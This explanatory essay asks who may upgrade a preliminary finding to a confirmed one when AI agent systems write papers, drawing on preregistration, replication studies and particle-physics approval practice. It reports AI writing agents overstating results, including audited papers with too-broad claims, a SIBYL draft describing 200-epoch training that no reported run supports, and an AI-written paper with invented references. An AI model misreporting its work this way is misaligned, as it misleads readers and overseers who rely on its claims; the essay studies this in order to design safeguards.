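# Who may upgrade a preliminary result when AI agents write scientific papers

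## Preliminary results and the AI agents that write them up

A preliminary result is a finding that nobody has yet tested on new evidence. It usually comes from a pilot, which is a small first trial, or from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers search data for patterns they did not predict. Scientists need such findings to decide what to study next, and most fields have customs, some of them formal rules, for keeping them separate from findings that have passed a proper test. Those customs developed among people who mostly wrote about experiments they had run themselves. Since 2024, programs built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, have been running experiments and writing complete papers about them. Whoever builds such a system has to decide which part of it may change "this looked promising in a pilot" to "this works", and has to write that decision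 down as a permission.

### Results, claims and scope

A result is whatever an experiment or analysis produced, such as a number, a comparison between two methods, a proof, or a failure. A claim is a sentence in a paper that asserts something about a result. A claim can easily stop matching its result, because a writer can strengthen the claim without changing the result.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *ScientistCrew*, tested their paper-writing system on a study small enough to check by hand. The study trained logistic regression, a simple method for sorting examples into classes, and two alternatives on two datasets in which up to 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. It can support a claim about how logistic regression performs with wrong labels on those datasets, but not one about how "linear classifiers" perform, since logistic regression is only one member of that family. The broader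 claim could report every number correctly and still have too wide a scope, which is the data, population, model, metric and conditions that a claim covers. Two people audited five finished papers by hand and found that the numbers were almost always right, but that the papers repeatedly made claims that were too broad in this way.

A confirmed result has passed a test that researchers fixed in advance, on evidence that did not suggest the result, within a stated scope. Researchers who choose the test after seeing the data can choose one that the result will pass. If they test a pattern on the same data in which they noticed it, the pattern will still appear even if it arose by chance. A confirmed result may still be false, and if it fails a later test, it should lose its confirmed status.

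### Upgrading, advancing and publishing

To upgrade a claim is to raise its recorded status, for example from pilot to confirmed. To downgrade it is to lower that status or narrow the claim's scope. To advance a project is to permit it to go on to its next stage, which may not change the status of any claim in it. To publish a text is to make it available to readers. People probably confuse these because a successful project often goes through all of them within a few months.

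*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. The system is a clear example of advancement. One agent tries each new idea on a subset of the test data, and a critic agent compares the outcome with the existing method. The critic then discards the idea, sends it back for tuning or approves it for the full set. Approval only entitles the idea to a larger experiment. The subset scores of approved ideas will tend to overstate how well they work, because the system picked those ideas for scoring well there. Even the full run doesn't automatically confirm an idea, because ScientistTwo may tune it again on the full set, and results on data used for tuning are no longer fresh evidence.

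Publication is also a poor substitute for confirmation. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* recounts how the makers of the AI Scientist, an early paper-writing system, submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, which accepted one. Jeff Clune, one of the makers, called the papers "okay but not great", and their faults included invented references and duplicated figures. Workshop reviewers normally judge a manuscript without rerunning the experiments.

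The check is lighter still on the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026 despite a cap on submissions per author, and Gault (2026) reported that its moderators were struggling to keep up. Conference reviewers face a similar load. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) counts 9,467 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 30,709 in 2026. It is still acceptable to publish a pilot, and it remains a pilot in print as long as the text calls it one.

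### How a paper-writing system works

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system, driven by a language model, that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Paper-writing systems usually combine several such agents, each with its own instructions. A planner picks the question and lists the experiments. An experimenter writes the code, runs it and saves the output. A writing agent turns the saved results into a paper. A critic looks for faults in the plan, the results or the draft, and a supervisor decides whether the project continues, changes direction or stops. The supervisor can be a person, but in SIBYL, the system presented in *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026), it is another agent.

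The order of work resembles that of a human laboratory. The project's website, Sibyl Research Team's *Sibyl Research System*, lists 19 stages, including a literature search, a plan, a pilot, a full experiment, a debate among six agents about the results, and the supervisor's decision to proceed or pivot. Writing begins only after that decision. The project must then pass a final check, or gate, which requires a review score of at least 8.0 and at least two rounds of work. The score measures the quality of the whole project as a reviewer sees it, so a project can score well even if its paper includes a pilot result that nobody has followed up.

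The agents communicate largely through shared files. In SIBYL each agent starts as a fresh process and loads its instructions from disk, so the writing agent has no memory of the experiment. It has only the number and whatever the experimenter saved with it. If no file records that the number came from a pilot, the writing agent may have no way of finding out, and it will still write the number up. ScientistCrew's 30 agents therefore pass each other files in a fixed form, which ordinary code checks at every hand-off. One of these files is a claim ledger, which is kept separate from the manuscript and lists every claim the paper may make, with its scope, evidence and strength. The writing agents may state only the claims in the ledger.

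Much simpler arrangements also work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a single research agent formulates the question, runs the study and writes the paper. A management agent starts the research agent and passes messages along, and a critic comments once on the candidate questions. A reviewer built on another family of models then reruns the study from its records before the research agent revises. The records include each claim, its evidence and whether the claim is exploratory. The research agent thus labels the same findings that it produces and writes up.

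By late 2026 such systems produce many papers, and many of them are competent. ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from leading conferences, taking an average of about two and a half days and $3,765 per paper. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted human-written ones and rated the two groups equal overall. All five of Fujimura's reported runs produced a revised paper using a laptop for the computation, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave ordinary coding agents little more than a topic and an instruction to keep going. In a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate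 that a full review would take them months. Outsiders are often less able to check such work. Of 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### A pilot with 5,000 images

A pilot from one of SIBYL's own projects is a small example of what a writing agent has to work with. The project studied image augmentation, which means altering training images, for instance by flipping or cropping them, so that a network learns from more variety. It used ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The pilot trained on 5,000 of those images for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Wang and colleagues report a spread of 2.68 percentage points, presumably the gap in accuracy between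 the best and worst augmentation settings.

That was enough for a "go" signal, meaning that the direction deserved a larger test. But the larger experiments were still missing, and SIBYL blocked full-scale claims. Of the 20 tasks the system was tracking, 18 had finished and two had failed, but SIBYL's own review gave the work 4.0 out of 10 because the step to full scale remained blocked. The supervisor could tell from the task count that most of the code had run, but not whether the spread would hold up in the larger experiments.

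There are two reasons to doubt that it would. The first is that training a network involves random choices, so the same setting run with a different random seed gives a somewhat different accuracy. If five augmentation settings were equally good, and changing the seed moved accuracy by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the five would still beat the worst by about 2.3 points on average, purely by chance. The second is that the training was short, which running more seeds would not fix. Augmentation makes the training images harder, so it often slows learning at first and improves accuracy only later. A ranking after 10 epochs on a tenth of the data could therefore reverse after 200 epochs on all of it.

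Four made-up sentences show where the line runs for a writing agent that has only this pilot.

| Sentence in a draft | May it stand? |
|---|---|
| "In a pilot on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained for 10 epochs, the augmentation settings differed by up to 2.68 points." | Yes. It reports the result at its own scope and names it a pilot. |
| "The spread justifies a full-scale comparison." | Yes. It argues for advancement and asserts nothing about which setting is better. |
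| "The best setting improves ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10." | No. It drops the pilot conditions, so a reader will take it for the outcome of full training. |
| "The best setting improves image recognition." | No. It also extends to data and networks that nobody tested. |

I think the third sentence is the dangerous one, because it contains no false number and a writing agent asked to tighten the first sentence could easily produce it.

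The project's later history suggests how easily that happens. Wang and colleagues found that the latest draft in their collection made claims about full-scale training for 200 epochs, while the source that reviewers had seen still described a 10-epoch pilot. They treat the mismatch as a failure to keep files consistent and report no 200-epoch run behind the draft. The reviewed source also described the pilot as a single-seed result on 100 samples, whereas the case notes give a subset of 5,000. This difference matters because, if the 100 samples were test images, an accuracy of around 60% would have a standard error of about five points, nearly twice the spread that led to the "go" signal.

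### The proposed rule

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to limit what each role may do. A writer "cannot upgrade a pilot result", and a supervisor "can allow advancement only with scoped risks". The writing agent draws on a registry of claims already labeled by maturity, and it cannot change a label by improving the prose. The supervisor may send the image-augmentation project on to its full experiment, provided the record states what remains unconfirmed. The evidence that this works comes from the builders' retrospective review of their own projects. They offer it as support for the design and do not compare their system with others.

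The rule bars the writing agent from upgrading a preliminary result but doesn't specify who may. The supervisor's permission to advance doesn't settle this, because advancing leaves a claim's status unchanged. For the image-augmentation project, somebody would still have to decide whether one 200-epoch run on all 50,000 images is enough or whether the comparison needs several seeds, and whether the agent that proposed the winning setting may judge the outcome. Somebody also has to decide whether, until that judgment, other experiments may build on the pilot and a draft that reports it may leave the system.

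## How human science separates exploratory findings from confirmed ones

People need some agreement on what upgrading a result requires before they can decide who may do it. Methodologists agreed on much of this long before any AI system wrote a paper. Their central principle is that the same data cannot both suggest a finding and confirm it.

### Why the data that suggested a pattern cannot test it

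The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot argued in 1956 that statistical inference makes sense only for research that tests a hypothesis. His article appeared in English in 2014 as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*. De Groot accepted that researchers may run significance tests while exploring, but said they must not treat the outcome as evidence.

A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose a doctor browses the records of 200 patients, notices that the left-handed ones recovered faster, and then tests for an effect of left-handedness on the same records. The test will probably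 come out significant, because a difference large enough for her to notice is often large enough to be significant. If she tested the records of new patients, an effect that doesn't exist would come out significant only 5% of the time.

If the doctor had run 20 independent tests on traits that make no difference, she would have had about a 64% chance of at least one false positive, because the chance of all 20 coming out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Knowing that she ran 20 tests, she could compensate by requiring a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. But if she had browsed the data instead, she couldn't make this correction, because she would have noticed a pattern in age, season or hospital ward just as readily, and nobody can say how many patterns she would have been willing to report.

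De Groot called it "a serious offense against the social ethics of science" to present exploratory work as if it had been a test (quoted in Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). He also complained that researchers used the word "exploratory" to rescue tests they had carried out badly (The Low Countries, 2024). The American statistician John Tukey, who popularized the term "exploratory data analysis" in the 1970s, had a higher opinion of exploration. He compared it to detective work and confirmation to a trial, which cannot take place until a detective has found some clues.

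According to *Preregistration of exploratory research*, exploration dominates the biomedical literature, and many articles claim to have discovered a phenomenon and confirmed it in the same experiment. Separating the two steps doesn't always require a new experiment. The doctor could have set aside half of her records before she started browsing, and then tested left-handedness once on that half. Machine-learning researchers hold back a test set for the same reason.

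### How much a positive result is worth

Even an honest, planned test leaves more doubt than the 5% threshold suggests. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive findings that are true:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. The probability that a false hypothesis passes the test is α, usually 0.05. A true hypothesis fails with probability β and passes with probability 1 − β, which statisticians call the power of the test. Larger samples and larger effects increase power.

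Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so R = 0.1. With α = 0.05, 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses will pass. If the studies are small and have a power of 0.2, 20 of the true hypotheses will also pass. Then 20 of the 70 passing hypotheses are true, and the PPV is about 29%. At a power of 0.8, 80 of the 130 passing hypotheses are true, and the PPV is about 62%.

Suppose that independent teams retest those 130 positive findings on fresh data, again at a power of 0.8. Of the 80 true findings, 64 pass again, along with two or three of the 50 false ones. About 96% of the findings that pass both tests are therefore true. The formula gives the same result if R is 80/50, the odds after the first test.

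| What the finding has passed | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small study (power 0.2) | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| One large study (power 0.8) | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| A small study, then a large one on fresh data | 16 | 2.5 | 86% |
| Two large studies on separate data | 64 | 2.5 | 96% |

A small pilot followed by a proper test therefore does much better than a large study alone, but the pilot misses 80 of the 100 true hypotheses.

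These figures assume that the analysis and reporting are unbiased. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as findings. If u is 0.1, the PPV of the large study falls from 62% to 36%. A second, independent study with the same level of bias raises it only to 76%, whereas an unbiased one raises it to 90%. His definition of bias includes how researchers present their results as well as how they analyze them, so a writing agent that describes an inconclusive pilot as a success adds to u even if it leaves the numbers unchanged.

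Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates what a study can show, so that his conclusion is partly built into the assumptions. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formulas work with any significance threshold. The threshold makes a large difference. With α at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the large study in the example has a PPV of 94% without any replication, and physicists get much of their confidence from thresholds far stricter than that. The dispute is about how bad the literature is, and on either side's position, exploratory data are still not a fair test of a pattern found in them.

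Genetics had already shown how low R can be when researchers search widely. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

### Pilots and confirmatory trials in medicine

*Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* explains that in medicine, phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials are exploratory and phase 3 trials are confirmatory, whereas the social sciences have lacked such clear labels. Ioannidis estimates that a positive finding is true about 25% of the time if it comes from an underpowered early-phase trial, and about 85% of the time if it comes from a well-run randomized trial of a hypothesis that had even odds of being true before the trial.

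ICH E9 (1998), the statistical guideline that drug regulators share, defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled trial that tests hypotheses stated in advance. Exploratory trials can add to the total evidence, but they cannot serve as the formal proof that a drug works. Under the guideline, one trial may have both confirmatory and exploratory parts. For example, a phase 3 trial might confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure and, in an unplanned analysis, suggest that it works best in women. The second finding is still exploratory, however large and careful the trial was. A system that gave the whole project one status would mislabel one of the two findings.

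A pilot trial shows whether a full trial is feasible, for instance whether enough patients will enroll and stay to the end. Under the reporting standard for pilot trials, a 2016 extension of the CONSORT checklist for randomized trials, authors should identify the study as a pilot in its title and report any criteria they set beforehand for proceeding to a full trial. The standard discourages using the pilot to test whether the treatment works.

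If a treatment's true benefit is a modest 0.3 standard deviations, a pilot with 30 patients per group has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant benefit. The observed benefit would have to be at least 0.5 standard deviations to be significant, so every successful pilot overstates the true benefit by two thirds or more. Investigators who planned a confirmatory trial with 80% power to detect a benefit of 0.5 would enroll about 64 patients per group. That trial would have only about 40% power to detect the true benefit, so it would more likely than not fail to confirm a treatment that works. Whoever plans the confirmatory experiment should therefore size it for the smallest effect worth knowing about, rather than the effect seen in the pilot.

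### Fixing the test in advance

Fresh data are not enough to confirm a finding if researchers can still choose among analyses after seeing them. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers put their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a dated public record before they collect the data. Chambers and Tzavella trace the idea to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that scientists should state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. In medicine, a 1997 US law required trials to be registered, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the main committee of medical journal editors would not publish an unregistered trial.

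For SIBYL's image-augmentation experiment, the researchers would write such a plan after the pilot and before starting the 200-epoch runs. It would name the augmentation setting that did best in the pilot and the one it has to beat. It would also fix the number of random seeds, the test images, the statistical test and the smallest difference in accuracy that counts. The full experiment would then test that one setting. If the researchers instead ran all the settings again and reported the best one, they would be exploring a second time with more compute. They could still do that if they labeled the outcome exploratory.

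Ordinary preregistration leaves the journal free to reject a study with a dull outcome. Registered Reports, which the journal *Cortex* and two others began offering in 2013, close that gap by moving the decision to publish ahead of the results:

1. The authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, along with any preliminary data.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan and the authors revise it. If the plan is good enough, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish whatever the results are, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence.
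3. The authors register the approved plan, publicly or under a temporary embargo.
4. They carry out the study and submit the full paper, in which they label any analysis that they did not plan.
5. Reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions. They may not reopen the question of whether the methods were good, and the editor may not reject the paper because of its results.

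Under this procedure, the journal publishes the paper whether or not the hypothesis passes, so publication doesn't imply confirmation. The authors also cannot decide afterward which of their analyses was the real test. Variants can lose some of these protections. In results-blind review, the reviewers don't see the results but the authors already have them, so the authors may have picked the analysis that worked. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn more generally that some publishing formats allow flexible analysis to be presented as confirmatory.

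Researchers also depart from their plans, often without telling readers. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe how 67 teams checked articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the 67 reports covered preregistered work, and in 42 of those the published study deviated from the plan. In 17 of the 42, the paper disclosed no deviation. Most plans named the main outcome and the statistical model, but fewer than half covered data cleaning and fewer than a tenth covered corrections for testing several hypotheses. A deviation may be harmless or even an improvement, but a system that accepts the existence of a plan as proof of confirmation would have missed all 17 undisclosed cases. Finding them required comparing each paper with its plan.

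### Fewer positive results

If selective reporting inflates the share of positive results in journals, that share should be lower when journals accept studies before the results are known, as they do with Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports they found in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each article, which was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

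The 96% figure is implausible by itself. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, the share of positive results could not exceed the studies' average power, and *Positive result rates in psychology* notes that the field is notorious for low power. The 44% figure is much easier to believe. If those studies had a power of 0.8, about half of their hypotheses would be true, a far higher share than in the worked example above, which had one true hypothesis for every ten false ones.

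Some of the gap may have other causes, because nobody randomly assigned studies to the two formats. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors with guaranteed publication may test riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract researchers who were already careful. These explanations could account for part of the 52-point difference, but they don't explain the 96% success rate of ordinary articles. Chambers and Tzavella also report an experiment in which 353 scientists rated Registered Reports well above ordinary papers for rigor and found no clear difference in novelty, so the lower success rate doesn't seem to come from less original or less rigorous studies.

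### Testing published findings again

Repeating studies gives the most direct evidence of how well published claims hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the largest recent attempt, the SCORE project, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Its teams retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used.

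The replication rate was 49.3% when each paper counted once and 55.1% when each claim counted separately. A finding replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the original pattern. About 40% of the papers gave no significant result the second time, and nearly 10% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10.

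A failed replication is weaker evidence against a claim than it looks. The replications had a median power of 99.6%, but only to detect effects as large as the original ones. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with that power takes about 330 participants. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of that size would detect it only about 44% of the time. Some of the claims that failed to replicate are therefore probably true, but with much smaller effects than first reported.

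Even the word "replicated" needs a definition. The project applied 13 different measures of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm verdict. Combining each pair of studies with methods that correct for bias in the original gave estimates much closer to the replication's. Anyone who confirms results based on a replication has to choose the measure of success before seeing the outcome, because otherwise they could upgrade a weak finding by choosing a measure that it passes.

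The SCORE papers mostly predate the spread of preregistration in these fields, so the figures describe the older habits better than the current ones.

### Whether the date of the plan matters

Some critics accept that researchers fool themselves but doubt that confirmation depends on who recorded a hypothesis or when. Their standard is the severe test, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes as one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A test can be severe without preregistration. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in 1915, and the theory contained no constant that he could have adjusted to fit it.

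Preregistration is not sufficient either. A team could register the prediction that pupils who chose extra tutoring will outscore those who did not, and follow its plan exactly. The prediction would probably come true even if the tutoring were useless, because keener pupils choose tutoring.

FORRT's *Confirmatory Research*, a reading list from a group that teaches open-science methods, includes an article that calls the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research misguided. It starts from the view that good theories are hard to vary, as Einstein's was. Another article on the list disputes that p-values lose their meaning in exploration. On that view, a researcher who draws a separate conclusion from each of 20 tests has a 5% error rate for each one, and the 64% error rate applies only to the claim that at least one of the 20 effects is real. This is correct, but a reader usually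 sees only the test that succeeded, and in a search through 20 useless traits every such success is false.

*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that the labels often conflate whether researchers stated their hypothesis beforehand with whether they planned their analysis beforehand. A team that states its hypothesis but doesn't plan its analysis still has many ways to analyze the data, and can choose one that gives the result it predicted.

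The psychologist Daniël Lakens gave the best-known reply to the critics. He argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, though it does not make the test severe, because they can see what the researchers might have changed and did not. This seems right, and it matters more when theory does not predict the result. No theory dictates which image-augmentation setting should win on CIFAR-10 or by how much, for example, so a researcher could explain one winner as easily as another. Readers of such a result have little to judge it by except a plan written before the run. But the critics' tutoring problem remains. Software can verify that the plan is older than the data, but somebody still has to read it and judge whether a false claim would have failed the planned test.

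### Experiments on AI agents

Researchers have started to apply the same rules to computational research, where a new experiment may cost almost nothing. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) applies them to studies of statistical methods and discusses HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known, in which a researcher finds a pattern and then, sometimes without realizing it, writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first.

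*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes preregistering behavioral experiments that use language models as participants. To show the need for this, Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying features such as the model, the system prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

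Vaccaro's template has fields for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for excluding malformed answers. It also has a field, which ordinary preregistrations often lack, where researchers disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot work, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. If a pilot is meant to settle some detail of the main experiment, they write the decision rule beforehand, for example using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

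The economist John Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think it works for human experiments because high costs already discourage people from running many versions. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that a written commitment has to supply the restraint that cost used to provide. Vaccaro's argument is stronger if the reader cannot see the discarded runs. If all 2,430 versions tested an effect that did not exist, about 120 would still be significant at the 0.05 level, and others could reproduce any of these false positives exactly if its code were published.

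Horton's point has some force, because a researcher can explore for a week, keep the version that worked and register it as a new plan. The template counters this with the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro acknowledges that both depend on the researcher's honesty. If the researcher chose the prompt because it produced the effect, a rerun with new random seeds would show only that the effect is stable for that prompt, while the paper's claim is usually about language models in general. Confirming the broader claim requires prompts and models that were not used in the search. Vaccaro would have researchers list all of them in advance and report the result for every one.

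## Who may declare a result confirmed in human science

A plan written in advance defines what counts as passing a test, but someone still has to declare that a finding has passed. At the large particle-physics experiments, colleagues who did not do the analysis must approve a result before anyone shows it to outsiders. In astronomy, anyone can announce a planet, but the staff of a NASA archive decide which announcements go on its list. In psychology, most of biology and machine learning, nobody has that authority, and a finding becomes accepted when enough people rely on it.

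### Three sigma and five sigma

Physicists often find a new particle as a bump in a graph. If a particle decays into two photons, the detector measures the photons and a program calculates what the particle's mass would have been. Ordinary collisions give a smooth curve of such masses, and a new particle adds a bump at its mass. Chance also makes bumps, so physicists calculate a p-value and express it in standard deviations (σ). By convention, a 3σ result counts as "evidence for" a particle and a 5σ result as its "discovery", according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019). Journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for a result below 5σ, according to Lyons's *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013).

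*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, and the expected number of false ones is easy to calculate from that figure.

| Size of bump | Probability by chance | Expected false bumps a year |
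|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03, or one every 35 years |

Rosenfeld told experimenters to treat anything below about 5σ as only "a call for a repeat of the experiment". A 3σ bump therefore advanced a project to further data collection without changing the status of the claim. He also knew that enthusiasm could make a bump seem more significant than it was. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones. The first experimenter to use it picked out two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

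The calculation depends on how many places the physicists looked. The local significance of a bump reflects how likely one that large is to appear by chance at that mass, and the global significance reflects how likely one is to appear anywhere in the range they searched. When ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, corrected for its search range, the significance of its result fell from 5.9σ to 5.1σ. A graduate student might count only the range of her own search, while the head of the experiment could count every search its members ran. Grosso and colleagues ask authors to say which definition they used. They also propose applying the 5σ threshold to the global significance, whereas physicists now usually apply it to the local one.

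Lyons calls a uniform 5σ threshold "far too blunt a tool". He suggests 3σ for single top quark production, which theory already predicted; 7σ for supersymmetry, a speculative family of undiscovered particles; and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He offers these numbers to start a discussion, and physicists have not adopted them. Physicists have always applied the 5σ convention somewhat loosely. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* recounts that the two teams searching for the top quark declined to claim a discovery at a p-value of about 0.001. They claimed it after roughly doubling their data, at p-values of one and two in a million, slightly short of 5σ.

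### Approval inside ATLAS and CMS

ATLAS is a collaboration of about 3,000 people who run a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how ATLAS approves a paper for publication. An Editorial Board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration twice, with an approval meeting after the first round. Finally, the chair of the publication committee signs it off, followed by the Spokesperson, who heads the collaboration and is responsible for the quality of its results.

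The procedure at CMS is similar. Once the coordinators of a working group are satisfied with an analysis, its authors present it at a "pre-approval" meeting. A review committee, typically of three people, then takes over responsibility from the working group. The authors freeze their documentation two weeks before the approval talk so that members can read it beforehand. After the talk, the committee either approves the analysis or asks for more work.

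These reviewers belong to the collaboration and usually sign the paper themselves, because nearly every member signs every paper. But the people who did the analysis cannot approve it. ATLAS and CMS also check each other's results, since they use detectors of different designs to record separate collisions.

When a result is ready for a conference before the full paper is, ATLAS releases it in a conference note and CMS in a Physics Analysis Summary. ATLAS describes its conference notes as preliminary and keeps a public list of those that no later result has superseded. Speakers must also label individual figures. In comments on one set of slides, the ATLAS Physics Office told the speaker to put a reference beside every plot marked "Preliminary", and to replace the label "Internal" with "Work in progress" or use approved material. *Preliminary figures*, the guidance of the STAR collaboration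 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, also requires each preliminary figure to show the year, collision system and energy. The figure therefore still shows its status and much of its scope when someone copies it into another talk.

Collaboration members may not discuss unapproved results in public. In April 2011 somebody leaked an ATLAS memo in which four members reported a possible Higgs signal at 115 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for particle masses). Brumfiel's *Leaks of Confidential Data Add New Challenge* reports that many members spent Easter checking the claim, and that ATLAS published an analysis refuting it on 8 May. The ATLAS Spokesperson, Fabiola Gianotti, told reporters that only official results "should be taken seriously", according to Physics World. Live Science's *Scientists Abuzz Over Controversial Rumor that God Particle Has Been Detected* quotes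 a physicist named Stone, who went further, saying "this 'result' is not a result until the collaboration officially releases it". That is too strong, because the four members did have a result but lacked permission to make a public claim about it.

### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015 both experiments reported more photon pairs than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, six times the Higgs mass. No accepted theory predicted a particle at that mass. The ATLAS conference note, *Search for resonances decaying to photon pairs* (2015), calls the excess the "most significant deviation" in the data, gives its global significance as about 2σ, and claims neither evidence nor a discovery in its abstract.

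Theorists were less careful. Before the end of the month, *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) said that the two experiments "announced the observation of a new resonance", although it also reported a global significance of about 2σ for ATLAS and less than 1σ for CMS's new data. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two experiments' figures and called the result "strong evidence for new physics". By the following August, theorists had posted some 500 papers to explain the bump, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016).

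The collaborations did not join in. In June 2016 ATLAS submitted a full paper to a journal, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), which gives a local significance of up to 3.9σ and a global significance of 2.1σ. Chance would produce a bump that large at that particular mass about once in 21,000 tries, but anywhere in the mass range searched about once in 56. The result had gone through ATLAS's fullest internal review, but its status had not changed.

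Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reports that ATLAS found no significant excess near 750 GeV in the 2016 data, which were nearly four times as large as the 2015 set. His reanalysis of the 2015 data put the bump at 3.4σ. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a real particle of that apparent strength should have shown up at about 6.6σ in the 2016 data alone. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports that CMS found no significant excess near 750 GeV either.

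Everyone the collaborations had authority over treated the result as preliminary, so the collaborations had no claim to withdraw. They had no authority over the theorists, some of whom upgraded the result in the opening paragraphs of their papers. That isn't necessarily a reason to keep preliminary results secret. The theorists who wrote "if this is real" used the result as its label allowed, and those who wrote "observation" could have read the global significance in the abstract.

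### How a candidate becomes a planet

Astronomers first detected most known planets outside the solar system as small, regular dips in a star's brightness, which happen when a planet passes in front of the star. A small companion star or a pair of stars in the background can cause a similar dip. Until astronomers have ruled out these alternatives, they call the object a candidate.

Astronomers commonly promote a candidate planet in one of two ways. They can confirm it by measuring its mass, usually from the way its gravity makes its star wobble. If the star is too faint for that, they can validate the planet statistically, by calculating the probability that something else caused the dip in the star's light and accepting the planet if that probability is below a threshold, commonly 1%. In 2016 one team validated 1,284 planets from NASA's Kepler telescope at once. If each had carried the full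 1% risk, about 13 would be false.

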